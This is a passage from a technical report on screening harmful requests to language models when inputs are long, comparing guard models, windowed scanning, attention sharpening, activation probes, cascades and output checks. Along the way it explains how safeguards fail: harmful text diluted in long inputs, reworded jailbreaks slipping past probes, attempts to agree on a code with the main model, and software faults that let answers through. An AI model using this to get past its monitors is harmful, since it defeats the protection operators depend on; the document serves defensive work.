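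The delay may be too long for live conversations on some services. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends its window scan mainly for monitoring that runs separately from the live request, and an operator could run a whole-input check the same way. This check would come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but the operator could use it to find repeated misuse and collect examples for improving the live check.

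## Strengthening the screening model for long inputs

Scanning in windows causes more false alarms, and it can miss harm that isn't apparent in any single window. A team that wants to screen the whole input in one pass can replace the screening model, retrain it on long inputs, or adjust its attention at run time. Reasonable evidence supports run-time adjustment, but there is very little for retraining.

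### Choosing a replacement

Most screening models inherit their context window from a general language model, whose developer trained it to handle long text. The screening model's developer then trains it further on labelled examples, which Chen and colleagues say are almost always short. The usual tests are short too. In the 17 benchmarks they sampled, no set of prompts averages more than about 180 words, so a model can score well on all of them without processing a full page of text.

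Four screening models derived from Llama 3.1 8B show that the size of a model's context window poorly predicts how well it detects harmful inputs. All four inherit a 128,000-token window, and a 4,096-word input fills about 5% of it. At that length, NemotronGuardV2 caught 17% of harmful inputs, LlamaGuard3 26%, NemotronGuardV3 37% and GuardReasoner 63%. GuardReasoner also flagged fewer harmless inputs than either NemotronGuard model, so its higher recall doesn't come simply from labelling more text unsafe.

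The next table compares models on inputs of 16,384 words, or about 25,000 tokens, which fit within the context window of every model that has a result. The windows are those of the underlying language models. AprielGuard is an 8-billion-parameter screening model from the software company ServiceNow, described in *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025).

| Screening model | Context window (tokens) | Longest training input (tokens) | Independent result: unsafe recall | Independent result: false positive rate |
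|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 131,072 | Unclear | 78.6% | 20.6% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 32,768, or 131,072 with an extension | Unclear | 74.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 32,768 | Unclear | 62.8% | 8.7% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 128,000 | Unclear | 50.2% | 10.8% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 128,000 | Unclear | 15.7% | 1.9% |
| AprielGuard-8B | At least 32,000 | 32,000 | None known | None known |
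| HaloGuard 2.0 | Unclear | 2,048 | None known | None known |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard does better than PolyGuard on both measures. The choice between GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and Qwen3Guard depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. Among 1,000 requests of this length, ten of them harmful, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard would catch about eight and block about 200 harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard would catch about six and block 86. The ranking also changes with length. Qwen3Guard is ahead of GuardReasoner at this length, but at 32,768 words GuardReasoner has the higher recall, 44.5% against 33.5%. A team should therefore compare candidates at the input lengths in its own logs.

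All the results in the table come from Chen and colleagues' synthetic test, which no other team has repeated. The test covered only open models, so there are no comparable figures for hosted services such as Model Armor and Prompt Shields.

The choice of screening model should also depend on whether it will screen questions or answers. In the retrieved-document study, She and colleagues found that GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of five models when it screened questions but the least stable when it screened answers, where the added documents changed about 15% of its verdicts. The rankings of the three Llama Guard models also differed between the two tasks. For answers, stability also depended on which main model had written them, so a team that screens answers should test candidate screening models on text from its own main model.

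Some tests with long inputs can't show whether a longer window helps. kNNGuard, the detector that compares an input with stored examples, normally uses a text encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. Ronchetti replaced it with one that has a 32,768-token window. On harmful and harmless prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.894 to 0.847, on the scale where 0.5 is chance. The harmful subject ran throughout the harmful prompts, so the opening was enough to classify them. The short encoder would have done far worse if the harm had appeared only after the first 256 tokens. The two encoders also differ in design, so the window may not account for the whole difference.

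*Polish ModernBERT* (2026), a paper on language-understanding models for Polish, shows the same problem outside safety. Versions trained to read about 8,000 tokens scored roughly 5 points higher than 512-token versions on tasks chosen or built to test the handling of long documents. On ordinary datasets with some long examples, the gain was less than 1 point. The position test described earlier is more revealing for a screening model.

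### Training on long inputs

Little work has been published on training screening models with long or padded inputs, and AprielGuard is the clearest example so far. Chen and colleagues leave retraining outside the scope of their study, and She and colleagues recommend changes to training as future work.

ServiceNow trained the model on about 328,000 synthetic examples, including single prompts, conversations and records of AI agents using tools. The examples ran to as many as 32,000 tokens, but Kasundra and colleagues do not say how many were close to that length. They tested the model on 282 inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports and long conversations. In some of these, they had inserted harmful text or planted instructions at various depths.

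| AprielGuard on long inputs | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful content, with written reasoning | 78% | 0% |
| Attacks on the main model | 98% | 11% |
| Attacks on the main model, with written reasoning | 94% | 10% |

These figures are much better than any in the independent test, but the developer reported them and the sample was small. If half of the inputs were harmful, the 96% would be consistent with a true recall of about 91% to 98%. More than half of the inputs were shorter than 16,000 tokens, and the paper doesn't break the results down by length, so a decline near 32,000 tokens could go unnoticed. The team also didn't train a second version without the long examples, which would have shown how much those examples contributed.

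A larger in-house test, on 4,326 agent records of up to 32,000 tokens, compared AprielGuard with other models. AprielGuard caught 77% of the harmful content with a false positive rate of 2%. At the same false positive rate, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught 46% and Qwen3Guard's strict setting caught 25%. On public benchmarks, Qwen3Guard had been slightly ahead of AprielGuard, with a recall of 94% against 89%. Training on long inputs may explain part of this reversal. Another reason may be that AprielGuard's training data included agent records, while that of most of the other models probably did not.

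Ronchetti made a more controlled comparison, though without training a model. kNNGuard uses stored examples in place of training data, and these were all short. Replacing them with 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples of more than 512 tokens raised the score on long prompts from 0.554 to 0.722 for the part of the detector that uses a language model's internal states. A half-and-half mixture of short and long examples raised it only to 0.672. The mixture also lowered the full detector's score on short prompts, from 0.810 to 0.791 with one language model and from 0.746 to 0.700 with another. Keeping separate sets of short and long examples, and choosing between them by input length, avoided that loss. The study used two small models and prompts of up to about 6,500 tokens.

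Research on main models, cited by Ghorbanpour and Fraser, offers some indirect support: targeted safety training partly offset the decline in safe behaviour on long inputs. But that training teaches a model to answer safely, which is a different task from labelling someone else's text.

A team that retrains its own model could settle the question for its service by training two copies on the same labelled samples, and training one of them on those samples placed inside harmless documents of various lengths as well. The harmless samples need the same padding, or the model could learn that any passage that doesn't fit its surroundings is unsafe. The team should then compare the copies' recall at an equal false positive rate, using types of document that were not in the training data. It should also check short prompts for the kind of loss that Ronchetti found.

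Training on long examples takes a lot of compute. Ten thousand padded samples of 16,000 tokens each contain 160 million tokens, as many as about 533,000 ordinary samples of 300 tokens. Most of the extra compute is used in training, however, and a retrained model of the same size takes no longer to screen a request than the old one.

### Sharpening selected attention heads

Chen and colleagues tested a training-free method they call attention-head sharpening. It relies on their finding that a few attention heads favour the harmful passage at every input length, even as the passage's total share of attention shrinks.

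The first step is to find those heads, using test inputs in which the position of the harmful passage is known. For each head, the researchers divided the attention per token on the passage by the attention per token on the filler. They ranked the heads by this ratio at each of eight input lengths, averaged the ranks, and kept the top 1%, 5% or 10%. This selection is done once per screening model, before it goes into service.

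The second step changes the softmax calculation in the chosen heads. The model divides every score by a temperature *τ* below 1 before turning the scores into shares:

share of token *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ/*τ*) / (e^(*s*₁/*τ*) + e^(*s*₂/*τ*) + … + e^(*s*ₙ/*τ*))

In the toy case, each of the 50 harmful tokens has an attention score 2 points higher than each of the 30,000 harmless ones, and together they get 1.2% of the attention. Halving the temperature doubles the difference to 4 points. Each harmful token then has e⁴, or about 54.6, times the weight of a harmless one, and the harmful passage's share rises to 2,730 / 32,730, or 8.3%. The calculation doesn't require knowing where the passage is, so it works on new inputs.

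Sharpening enlarges every difference in score, including unhelpful ones. Suppose one harmless token in the toy case scores 4 points higher than the harmful tokens. At the normal temperature, it gets 1.3% of the attention. At half the temperature, it gets 83%, while the harmful passage's share rises only from 1.2% to 1.4%. The method therefore depends on choosing heads that rarely score harmless tokens above harmful ones. Some heads, for example, give most of their attention to the chat template, and sharpening those would strengthen the wrong signal.

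Very low temperatures can also reduce performance. With a temperature of 0.1 in 10% of the heads, the average F1 score on 256-word inputs fell from 82.7 to 79.0. A temperature of 0.5 in the same heads raised it slightly, to 83.7, and was the best setting at every length from 512 words upwards. On the longest inputs, this setting raised F1 from 40.2 to 56.2, still far below the 78.1 achieved with 256-word windows.

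The researchers also built an adaptive version that works like their adaptive window system but runs a second, sharpened pass instead of a window scan.

| Average over six screening models | No change | Sharpening | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over five tests | 61.8 | 74.3 | 83.6 |
| False positive rate, main test | 16.9% | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| Tokens processed on the longest inputs, relative to one pass | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

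Sharpening gained 12.6 points on average, compared with 21.8 for windowed scanning, but it added fewer false alarms and used less computation. Most of its extra computation comes from the second pass. A team that applied one fixed setting from the start would need only a single pass, with nearly the same amount of computation as the original.

On two sets of lengthened AI-written answers, F1 rose by 15 to 20 points while the false positive rate fell, from 26.3% to 20.4% in one and from 24.9% to 15.8% in the other. The gain therefore doesn't come merely from labelling more text unsafe. Some of the fall in false positives may reflect fewer unreadable outputs from the screening model, which the researchers count as false alarms when the text is harmless.

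The benefit of sharpening, like that of windows, depends on the screening model. The two NemotronGuard models gained 27 to 28 points and LlamaGuard3 gained 11.5, but Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard gained less than 2. For PolyGuard, sharpening was still better than windows, which brought no improvement.

The method requires access to the model's weights and to the software that runs it, which rules out hosted screening services. The change is small, because dividing a head's queries by the temperature just before the model compares them with the keys has the same effect as dividing the scores. A team would have to select the heads again after replacing or retraining the model.

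### More reasoning and clearer instructions

Two simpler adjustments need no access to a model's internals, but She et al. found that neither did much to stop retrieved documents from changing verdicts.

They first set the GPT-oss models to reason at greater length before answering. In about 20% of cases, the smaller model used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict. For the larger model, the share of verdicts that changed fell by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. A smaller share of the remaining changes on questions were for the worse, but the model still missed more harmful questions with documents than without them.

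The researchers also rewrote the screening instructions to warn that the text might contain retrieved documents and to tell the model to judge only the question or answer. This made all five models somewhat more stable when judging answers. On harmful questions, the benefit was uneven, and in most models the verdict changes that remained were more often for the worse. A team that tries new instructions should therefore count missed harm directly, because a model can change its verdict less often and still miss more harm.

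Reasoning can reduce detection. In AprielGuard's long-input test, it lowered recall on harmful content by 18 points. Models built to explain their verdicts don't reliably do better on long inputs. In Chen and colleagues' test at 32,768 words, GuardReasoner caught 44.5% of harmful inputs, while NemotronReasoning-4B, which also writes out its reasons, caught 14.6%.

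## Screening with the main model's own activations

Scanning in windows, retraining and attention sharpening all use a separate screening model, which has to read the text a second time. An operator who runs the main model can avoid this second reading by using the model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes for each token as it processes a request. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from these numbers. Because the main model computes them for everything it reads, a probe can cover the whole input, whatever its length. Dilution can still occur, however, because the probe has to combine thousands of token scores into one verdict.

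### How a probe screens a request

To build a probe, the operator runs labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the main model and saves the activations from one of its layers, often near the middle. If that layer has 4,096 activations per token, a linear probe, the simplest design, has 4,096 weights and one constant. It multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and the constant to get a score for the token. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until harmful prompts tend to score above zero and harmless ones below.

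The main model reads each new request as usual. The probe scores the tokens, combines the scores (a step called pooling) and compares the result with a threshold. If the result is over the threshold, the service can stop before the main model writes an answer, though it has already used the computation needed to read the input.

Screening with the main model's own activations removes the causes of incomplete coverage described earlier. The probe and the main model share tokens and a context window, so the operator has no separate limits to compare. If the application adds a retrieved document to the request, the probe can score that too. If something truncates the input, the main model doesn't read the missing text either.

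Probes also need very little computation. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred thousand operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

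Some probes use only the last token's activations. In most language models, a token can't draw on the text after it, so only the last token can reflect the whole input. But it gathers that information through attention, which gives a short passage less weight as the input grows. kNNGuard is one such probe, and Ronchetti names this dilution as one reason it performs worse on long prompts.

### How averaging brings dilution back

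Suppose a request has 10,000 tokens. A harmful passage of 50 tokens scores +5 per token, the other 9,950 tokens score −1 each, and the threshold is 0. The mean score is:

(50 × 5 − 9,950 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.97

The request passes even though the probe scored every harmful token as harmful. The passage contributes 250 points, and 250 harmless tokens are enough to cancel them, so a probe that averages the token scores would miss this passage in any request longer than 300 tokens.

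Other pooling rules give different results. In the formulas below, *v* is a token's score and *a* is a second number that determines the token's weight. The attention result assumes that *a* is 4 points higher for harmful tokens than for harmless ones.

| Pooling rule | Formula | Result with 10,000 tokens | Result with 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n* | −0.97 | −1.00 |
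| Attention | (e^(*a*₁)*v*₁ + … + e^(*a*ₙ)*v*ₙ) / (e^(*a*₁) + … + e^(*a*ₙ)) | +0.29 | −0.98 |
| MultiMax | Highest of *v*₁ to *v*ₙ | +5 | +5 |
| Rolling window of 10 tokens | Highest value, over all positions *t*, of (e^(*a*ₜ₋₉)*v*ₜ₋₉ + … + e^(*a*ₜ)*v*ₜ) / (e^(*a*ₜ₋₉) + … + e^(*a*ₜ)) | +5 | +5 |

Attention pooling is a weighted average that uses the same softmax calculation as the attention step inside a language model, so it has the same weakness. A 4-point lead keeps the result above zero until there are about 13,650 harmless tokens, after which the request passes. MultiMax and the rolling window don't have this limit because extra harmless text can't lower a maximum.

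The table shows one set of weights, called a head. Real probes often have several heads, and each can learn to detect a different sign of harm. A MultiMax probe finds the highest token score for each head and adds these maxima.

Ronchetti found that reading activations at more than one position helps. With long stored examples, the part of kNNGuard that uses a language model's activations scored 0.722 on long prompts, where 0.5 is chance. Reading the activations at every 256th token raised this to 0.828 with the average of the two highest scores and 0.815 with only the highest. The full detector did best, at 0.886, without reading the extra positions.

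Length can also change the activations themselves. In Ronchetti's tests on checking answers against source documents, the average similarity between harmless stored examples and new harmless inputs fell from 0.840 for short inputs to 0.255 for long ones in one model. A similarity of 1 would mean that their activations pointed in exactly the same direction. The toy example assumes that a token scores the same in any request, but a probe trained on short prompts may score individual tokens less accurately in long ones, whatever the pooling rule.

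### Why taking a maximum can cause false alarms

When a probe uses the maximum score across tokens, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens. The same happens with windows, but a request has far more tokens than windows. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the false positive rate would be 0.1% for requests of 1,000 tokens, 1% for 10,000 and 59% for 900,000. The real increase should be smaller because neighbouring tokens' scores are correlated.

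A rolling window reduces these errors by requiring several neighbouring tokens to score highly. If one harmless token scores +8 by accident and the tokens around it score −1, the maximum is +8 but the best plain 10-token average is −0.1, so the request passes. Anthropic's researchers average scores over 16 tokens during training for the same reason. But a window that is too long dilutes short passages again. With 1,000-token windows, the 50 harmful tokens in the example would raise the best average to only −0.7.

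Taking the maximum across tokens works best when the evidence is in only a few of them. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found this pattern when detecting false statements in long AI-written answers. In one model, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 percentage points as the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The prompts and the mix of true and false answers also changed, so length may not explain the whole increase.

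The maximum does less well when the meaning depends on the whole text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six pooling rules for recognising conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Attention, the mean and another weighted average did best overall. The maximum and the rolling window came close to these only on a set of medical records, and the last-token probe did poorly throughout. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), however, the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, and the maximum for social and governance topics.

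Changing the pooling rule after training can also reduce accuracy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes on the last token and then took the maximum over the tokens that carried the relevant content. Taking the maximum was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons. An operator should therefore test a probe with the combination of training and pooling that the service will use.

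### Google DeepMind's test on very long inputs

The most useful evidence on probes and long inputs comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2026. The researchers wanted to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in its Gemini products. They trained most of the probes on short inputs only, then tested whether the probes still worked on inputs of around 900,000 tokens.

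| Type of prompt | Training | Choosing the threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about cybersecurity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless cybersecurity conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
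| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks reworded by another model | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one of the three stages. The training set has only 3,175 examples, although the published breakdown omits the two types of harmless cybersecurity prompt that the researchers say they used. The long prompts are synthetic and combine a request with the contents of public code repositories. The harmful requests appear at three different positions.

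The paper gives error rates for the long prompts without error bars. It lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but nearly all the percentages published for them correspond to whole numbers of prompts only if the total was 231. The researchers had removed long attacks whose original short version also appeared in the training data, which may explain the smaller number. The false positive rates fit the 812 harmless long prompts the paper lists. The ranges below are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from totals of 231 attacks and 812 harmless prompts.

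| Screening method | Long attacks missed | False positive rate on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% (96.9–99.8%) | 0.5% (0.2–1.3%) |
| Attention probe | 87.9% (83.0–91.5%) | 0% (0–0.5%) |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% (0.7–4.4%) | 13.5% (11.4–16.1%) |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% (0.1–2.4%) | 7.8% (6.1–9.8%) |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% (1.5–6.1%) | 1.2% (0.7–2.3%) |
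| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a screening prompt | 6.1% (3.6–9.9%) | 0.7% (0.3–1.6%) |

These ranges account only for the number of prompts. If the same harmful request appears at more than one position, the real uncertainty is greater.

The results follow the same pattern as the toy example. The mean and attention probes missed most of the attacks, while the probes that took a maximum caught nearly all of them but raised more false alarms. The paper says that attention probes flag too many long inputs, but in its own results they raised no false alarms and missed 88% of attacks.

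The rolling-window probe, which the researchers chose for their further experiments, had the best balance between catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Among 1,000 requests of this length, ten of them harmful, it would catch nine or ten of the harmful requests and block about 12 harmless ones. The MultiMax probe would also catch nearly all ten but block about 77 harmless requests, and the attention probe would catch one of the ten. The ranges for the rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash overlap in both columns, so the test doesn't show which is more accurate on long inputs.

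Some of the false alarms come from the choice of threshold. The researchers set each probe's threshold using short prompts, where a maximum is less likely to cause a false alarm. They also repeated the analysis with less weight on missed attacks, which favours stricter thresholds. One probe, trained with attention pooling but scored with MultiMax, had flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts and missed no long attacks. With the new weighting, it flagged 3.8% of those prompts and missed 2.2% of the attacks. The researchers may also have selected a different trained copy of the probe, so the threshold might not account for the whole change. The result still supports setting thresholds on complete requests, as with windows.

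A probe's final accuracy depends partly on the random weights it starts training with. The researchers trained 100 copies of each design and kept the one with the lowest error on the short validation prompts. They used resampling to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated this process. The rolling-window probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time and the linear mean probe every time. It was about level with the other two leading designs, beating them in 51% and 48% of samples. One of these two designs came from AlphaEvolve, an automated system that repeatedly rewrites and tests computer programs.

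The researchers combined the results on all the test sets into a single weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The rolling-window probe scored 2.64%, the attention probe 3.53% and the MultiMax probe 5.35%. Someone who looked only at these scores would prefer the attention probe to MultiMax and could overlook the attention probe's failure on long attacks. The researchers also claim that one of the probes outperformed every language model tested, but that probe's error was 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

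### Training a probe on long inputs

The researchers also trained an attention probe on long inputs. It missed 1.3% of long attacks instead of 88%, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. But the long training prompts probably came from the same synthetic process as the test prompts, so the result may overstate how well the probe handles other kinds of long documents.

Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Much of the difficulty is storing and loading activations. With 4,096 activations per token and two bytes per activation, a single layer's activations take up about 7.4 GB for a 900,000-token prompt and 2.5 MB for a 300-token prompt. The long training data didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' processors, so they built a system to load it in parts.

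Using a trained probe is much easier, because it can process the tokens in order and discard their activations. An attention probe stores only the current average and the total weight so far for each head. A rolling-window probe also stores the last ten scores and weights and the highest average so far, so neither probe needs more memory as the input grows.

The rolling-window probe achieved its results without any long training data, so changing the pooling rule is the better first step for a team with a limited budget. The team could then add long training examples if performance still declined with length in its own tests.

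### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A probe can also be the first stage of a cascade. The operator sets two thresholds, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, and the probe's score *s* determines what happens to the request:

- If *s* ≤ *τ*₁, the service passes the request.
- If *τ*₁ < *s* < *τ*₂, a larger language model decides.
- If *s* ≥ *τ*₂, the service blocks the request.

Moving the two thresholds further apart sends more requests to the larger model. The probe uses so little compute that those requests account for almost all the compute used in screening. Suppose the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per check and the probe uses 0.0001. Checking 10,000 requests of equal length with the larger model alone would take 10,000 units. A cascade that ran the probe on every request and sent 8% of them to the larger model would take 801.

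In the Gemini study, a cascade of the rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest overall error when it sent about 8% of cases to Flash, although the paper's appendix gives this share as about 3%. The researchers also report that a cascade can achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. This seems inconsistent with the 8% figure, because sending 8% of cases to Flash would normally cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The larger saving may describe a cheaper setting that sends fewer cases. Flash's cost also depends on the number of tokens, so the cascade would cost less if most of the doubtful requests were short.

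The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings by their results on the test data, which can make those settings look better than they would on new requests. An operator should choose both thresholds on one set of requests and measure the results on another.

Combining a probe with a language model can reduce errors because the two make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues also found that the combination could outperform either one alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. They sent the language model the cases with probe scores closest to the median and averaged the two models' scores. Anthropic's production system instead sends every request whose probe score is above a single threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, which can correct the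 probe's false alarms.

The pooling rule also determines whether dilution keeps a harmful request from reaching the larger model. If *τ*₁ were −0.5 in the toy example, the probe that takes the mean would score the request −0.97 and pass it, while the probe that uses a rolling window would score it +5 and either block it or send it for a second check.

The larger model, used in the second stage, must also detect attacks in long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, but the cheaper Flash-Lite missed 55%. An operator who chose Flash-Lite for this stage could therefore miss many attacks that the probe had correctly flagged. The tests by length and position should cover the second model alone as well as the complete cascade.

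### Where probes fall short

Building and running a probe requires access to the main model's activations. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has that access, but a company that uses a model through a hosted service usually doesn't and must rely on the provider to run a probe and explain what the probe covers. Each probe is fitted to one model's activations, so replacing the main model means training and testing the probe again.

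The Gemini results on long inputs cover only cyberattack misuse, with computer code as the surrounding text. The researchers also tested their designs with a different model on 12 public datasets covering other subjects. The ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the rolling-window probe when the training and test data were similar. These datasets don't show how the designs would perform on long legal documents, medical records or email threads. The long Gemini prompts were also close to the model's maximum length, so the study doesn't show how detection changes between a few thousand and several hundred thousand tokens.

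Harm that develops gradually is still hard to detect. In conversations that began innocently and became harmful over several turns, the rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Taking the maximum score across windows helps when one passage is clearly harmful, but it may miss harm that shows only as several weak signs.

The order of the text can also matter, because activations for earlier tokens can't reflect what comes later. When Ronchetti tested whether answers agreed with their source documents, reading extra positions lowered the score on long inputs from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer came at the end, so most of those positions held no information about it. A screening probe could have a similar problem if a document looked harmless until a later instruction revealed the user's purpose. Keeping the last token's score as a separate check might help, but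 the operator would have to test whether it detects enough additional attacks to justify the extra false alarms.

The Gemini study covered only inputs, so it doesn't show whether a probe could detect harm while the main model is writing an answer. A harmless-looking request can still produce a harmful response, which an input probe doesn't process.

Attackers who adapt to the defence are a more serious problem. On known jailbreaks, the rolling-window probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. When another language model had reworded the attacks to look more natural, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also warns that attackers can get around defences built on a model's internal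 states by optimising attacks against those defences.

A probe can also raise too many false alarms to be used on its own to block requests. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best language model detected 55%. They suggest using probes mainly to decide which conversations need a closer check, because a false alarm then uses some extra computation instead of turning away an honest user.

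## Limiting inputs and checking outputs

Windows, retraining and activation probes all help a classifier recognise harm, but they still miss some attacks. An operator can also adopt rules that work regardless of how good the classifier is, by controlling which text reaches the main model and what the model can do afterwards. These rules have drawbacks, mostly for honest users with long documents. Checking the main model's answer can also catch harm that the input check missed.

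### Forwarding only screened text

The main model should receive only text that the screening model has read. The simplest way to ensure this is to build the main model's input from the screened copy. If the screening software cuts a 20,000-token request to 512 tokens, the main model gets the same 512 tokens.

Some applications send text to the screening model and the main model by separate routes. They can compute a fingerprint (a short code that changes if the text does) for each piece of text and store it with the screening result. Just before text reaches the main model, the application blocks any piece whose fingerprint has no "safe" result. This also blocks text that another component changed after the check, so any reformatting has to happen before screening.

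Shortening a document can make the answer misleading. If a user asks for a summary of a 30,000-token report and the service cuts it to the 8,000 tokens it screens, the summary will cover about a quarter of the report. The service has to tell the user which part it read.

For most tasks, it is better to reject an over-limit request or hold it for a slower check. Rejection takes no extra computation, but the user has to split the report, and separate summaries may miss connections between chapters. Holding the request keeps the document whole while a window scan runs. If each of the 78 windows in the earlier example took 50 milliseconds and the operator could run eight at once, the scan would add half a second. Human review could take hours, which might suit a batch of contracts but not a live chat.

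The application should also treat text as unscreened if the check returns an error or an unreadable answer. This makes the service less reliable for honest users. If screening failed on 0.1% of 10,000 daily requests, the application would block about ten requests a day. Long requests would probably fail more often because they take longer to process. An automatic retry could recover some of the failed requests.

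### Screening documents and tool results as they arrive

An agent is a system in which the main model uses tools over many steps, so text keeps arriving after the user's first message. Suppose an agent runs 30 searches and each returns 2,000 tokens. Screening each result once, before the main model reads it, means processing 60,000 tokens. Rescreening all the accumulated results after every search would mean processing 930,000 tokens, and would dilute any harmful passage in the newest result with older text.

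Checking results separately can still cause many false alarms. If each result has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 26% of harmless tasks with 30 searches would have at least one false alarm. If the service leaves out only the flagged result, the user loses one source instead of the whole task. The service should tell the user what it left out, because that source may have been the important one. Separate checks also can't detect harm that appears only when several results are combined, so the whole-input check described earlier is still useful.

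An operator can save a document's screening result and reuse it until the document changes. Someone who asks ten questions about the same contract then waits for only one scan. The operator should discard saved results after changing the screening model or its threshold.

### Capping length and watching coverage

A length cap keeps requests within the range where the operator has shown that screening works. The operator can use the tests by length and position to set the cap at the longest input for which the screening model still meets the target for unsafe recall. The context window is a poor basis for the cap, since many models miss harm in inputs that easily fit within it. The cap also has to cover everything the main model reads, not just the latest message.

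A low cap on input length could block many users of a general assistant. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic sampled 1,000 exchanges from its Claude.ai service, and the inputs averaged 19,323 tokens. A few very long inputs can raise an average, so this figure doesn't show how many requests a 10,000-token cap would stop.

Setting a separate cap for each task inconveniences users less than a single cap. A customer-support chat may rarely need more than 4,000 tokens, while contract review may need 100,000 and justify slower screening. If the operator sets each cap so that 99% of past requests for that task fall below it, about 1% of similar requests will exceed it. In contract review, those requests could come from the same few clients every day, so these clients need an alternative such as a held scan.

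If the application forwards only screened text, even one request with coverage below 100% indicates a fault and should trigger an alert. Without an alert, a software update that started truncating the screening model's input could look like an improvement, because users would probably complain less. The alert barely affects users, and the log can store lengths and fingerprints instead of the documents.

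In Anthropic's tests of its 2025 system, one attack appeared to succeed completely because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper on the system's successor, also reports software faults that worked as jailbreaks, and it recommends testing the system end to end.

### Why it helps to check the answer

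Answers are often much shorter than requests. In Anthropic's sample, they averaged 607 tokens, about 1/32 of the average input length. A 51-token instruction in a 20,000-token request may produce an answer with no harmless text to dilute the harmful content. Checking the output also shows how the main model responded. If the model did not follow the harmful instruction, the service has no reason to block its answer.

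Attackers can disguise a request in many ways, but they usually need an answer they can understand. In the 2025 study, the output classifier did better on attacks that used techniques missing from the input classifier's training than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest this happened because a new kind of prompt doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of answer, and because some of these attacks made the main model's answers worse in ways that looked suspicious.

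A service that shows an answer word by word has to check it as it is being written. Anthropic's output classifier predicts after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. To test whether this happens early enough, the researchers took the answers to 10,000 attacks and cut each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17% of the attacks), the text before the cut was already harmful. An operator could reduce this leakage by holding back each batch of text until the classifier has checked the next one.

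### Where output checks fail

Long answers can also dilute harmful content, and the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier included AI-written answers. A screening model could therefore miss a harmful paragraph in a 10,000-word generated report, just as it could in a long prompt. Operators whose services write long documents should test the output check at those lengths and consider scanning answers in windows.

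An agent may also do harm before it writes any final text. If it sends an email at step 3 and summarises its work at step 12, checking the summary is too late to stop the email. The service has to check every proposed action before the software carries it out. An action can be very short, such as a file name and an email address, and look harmless by itself, so the service also has to compare it with the user's original request.

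An ordinary answer can also look harmless when seen without the request. Anthropic's researchers found this problem in their 2025 system and changed what the classifier reads.

### Anthropic's 2025 system

The original Constitutional Classifiers screened for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier read the input and another read only the answer. Because the answer classifier never saw the request, the researchers trained the input classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the main model.

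They measured how much each part contributed on a random sample of prompts from red teaming, in which people try to break a system's defences. Without safety training, the main model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this to about 14%, adding the input classifier to 2%, and adding the output classifier to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of those that remained.

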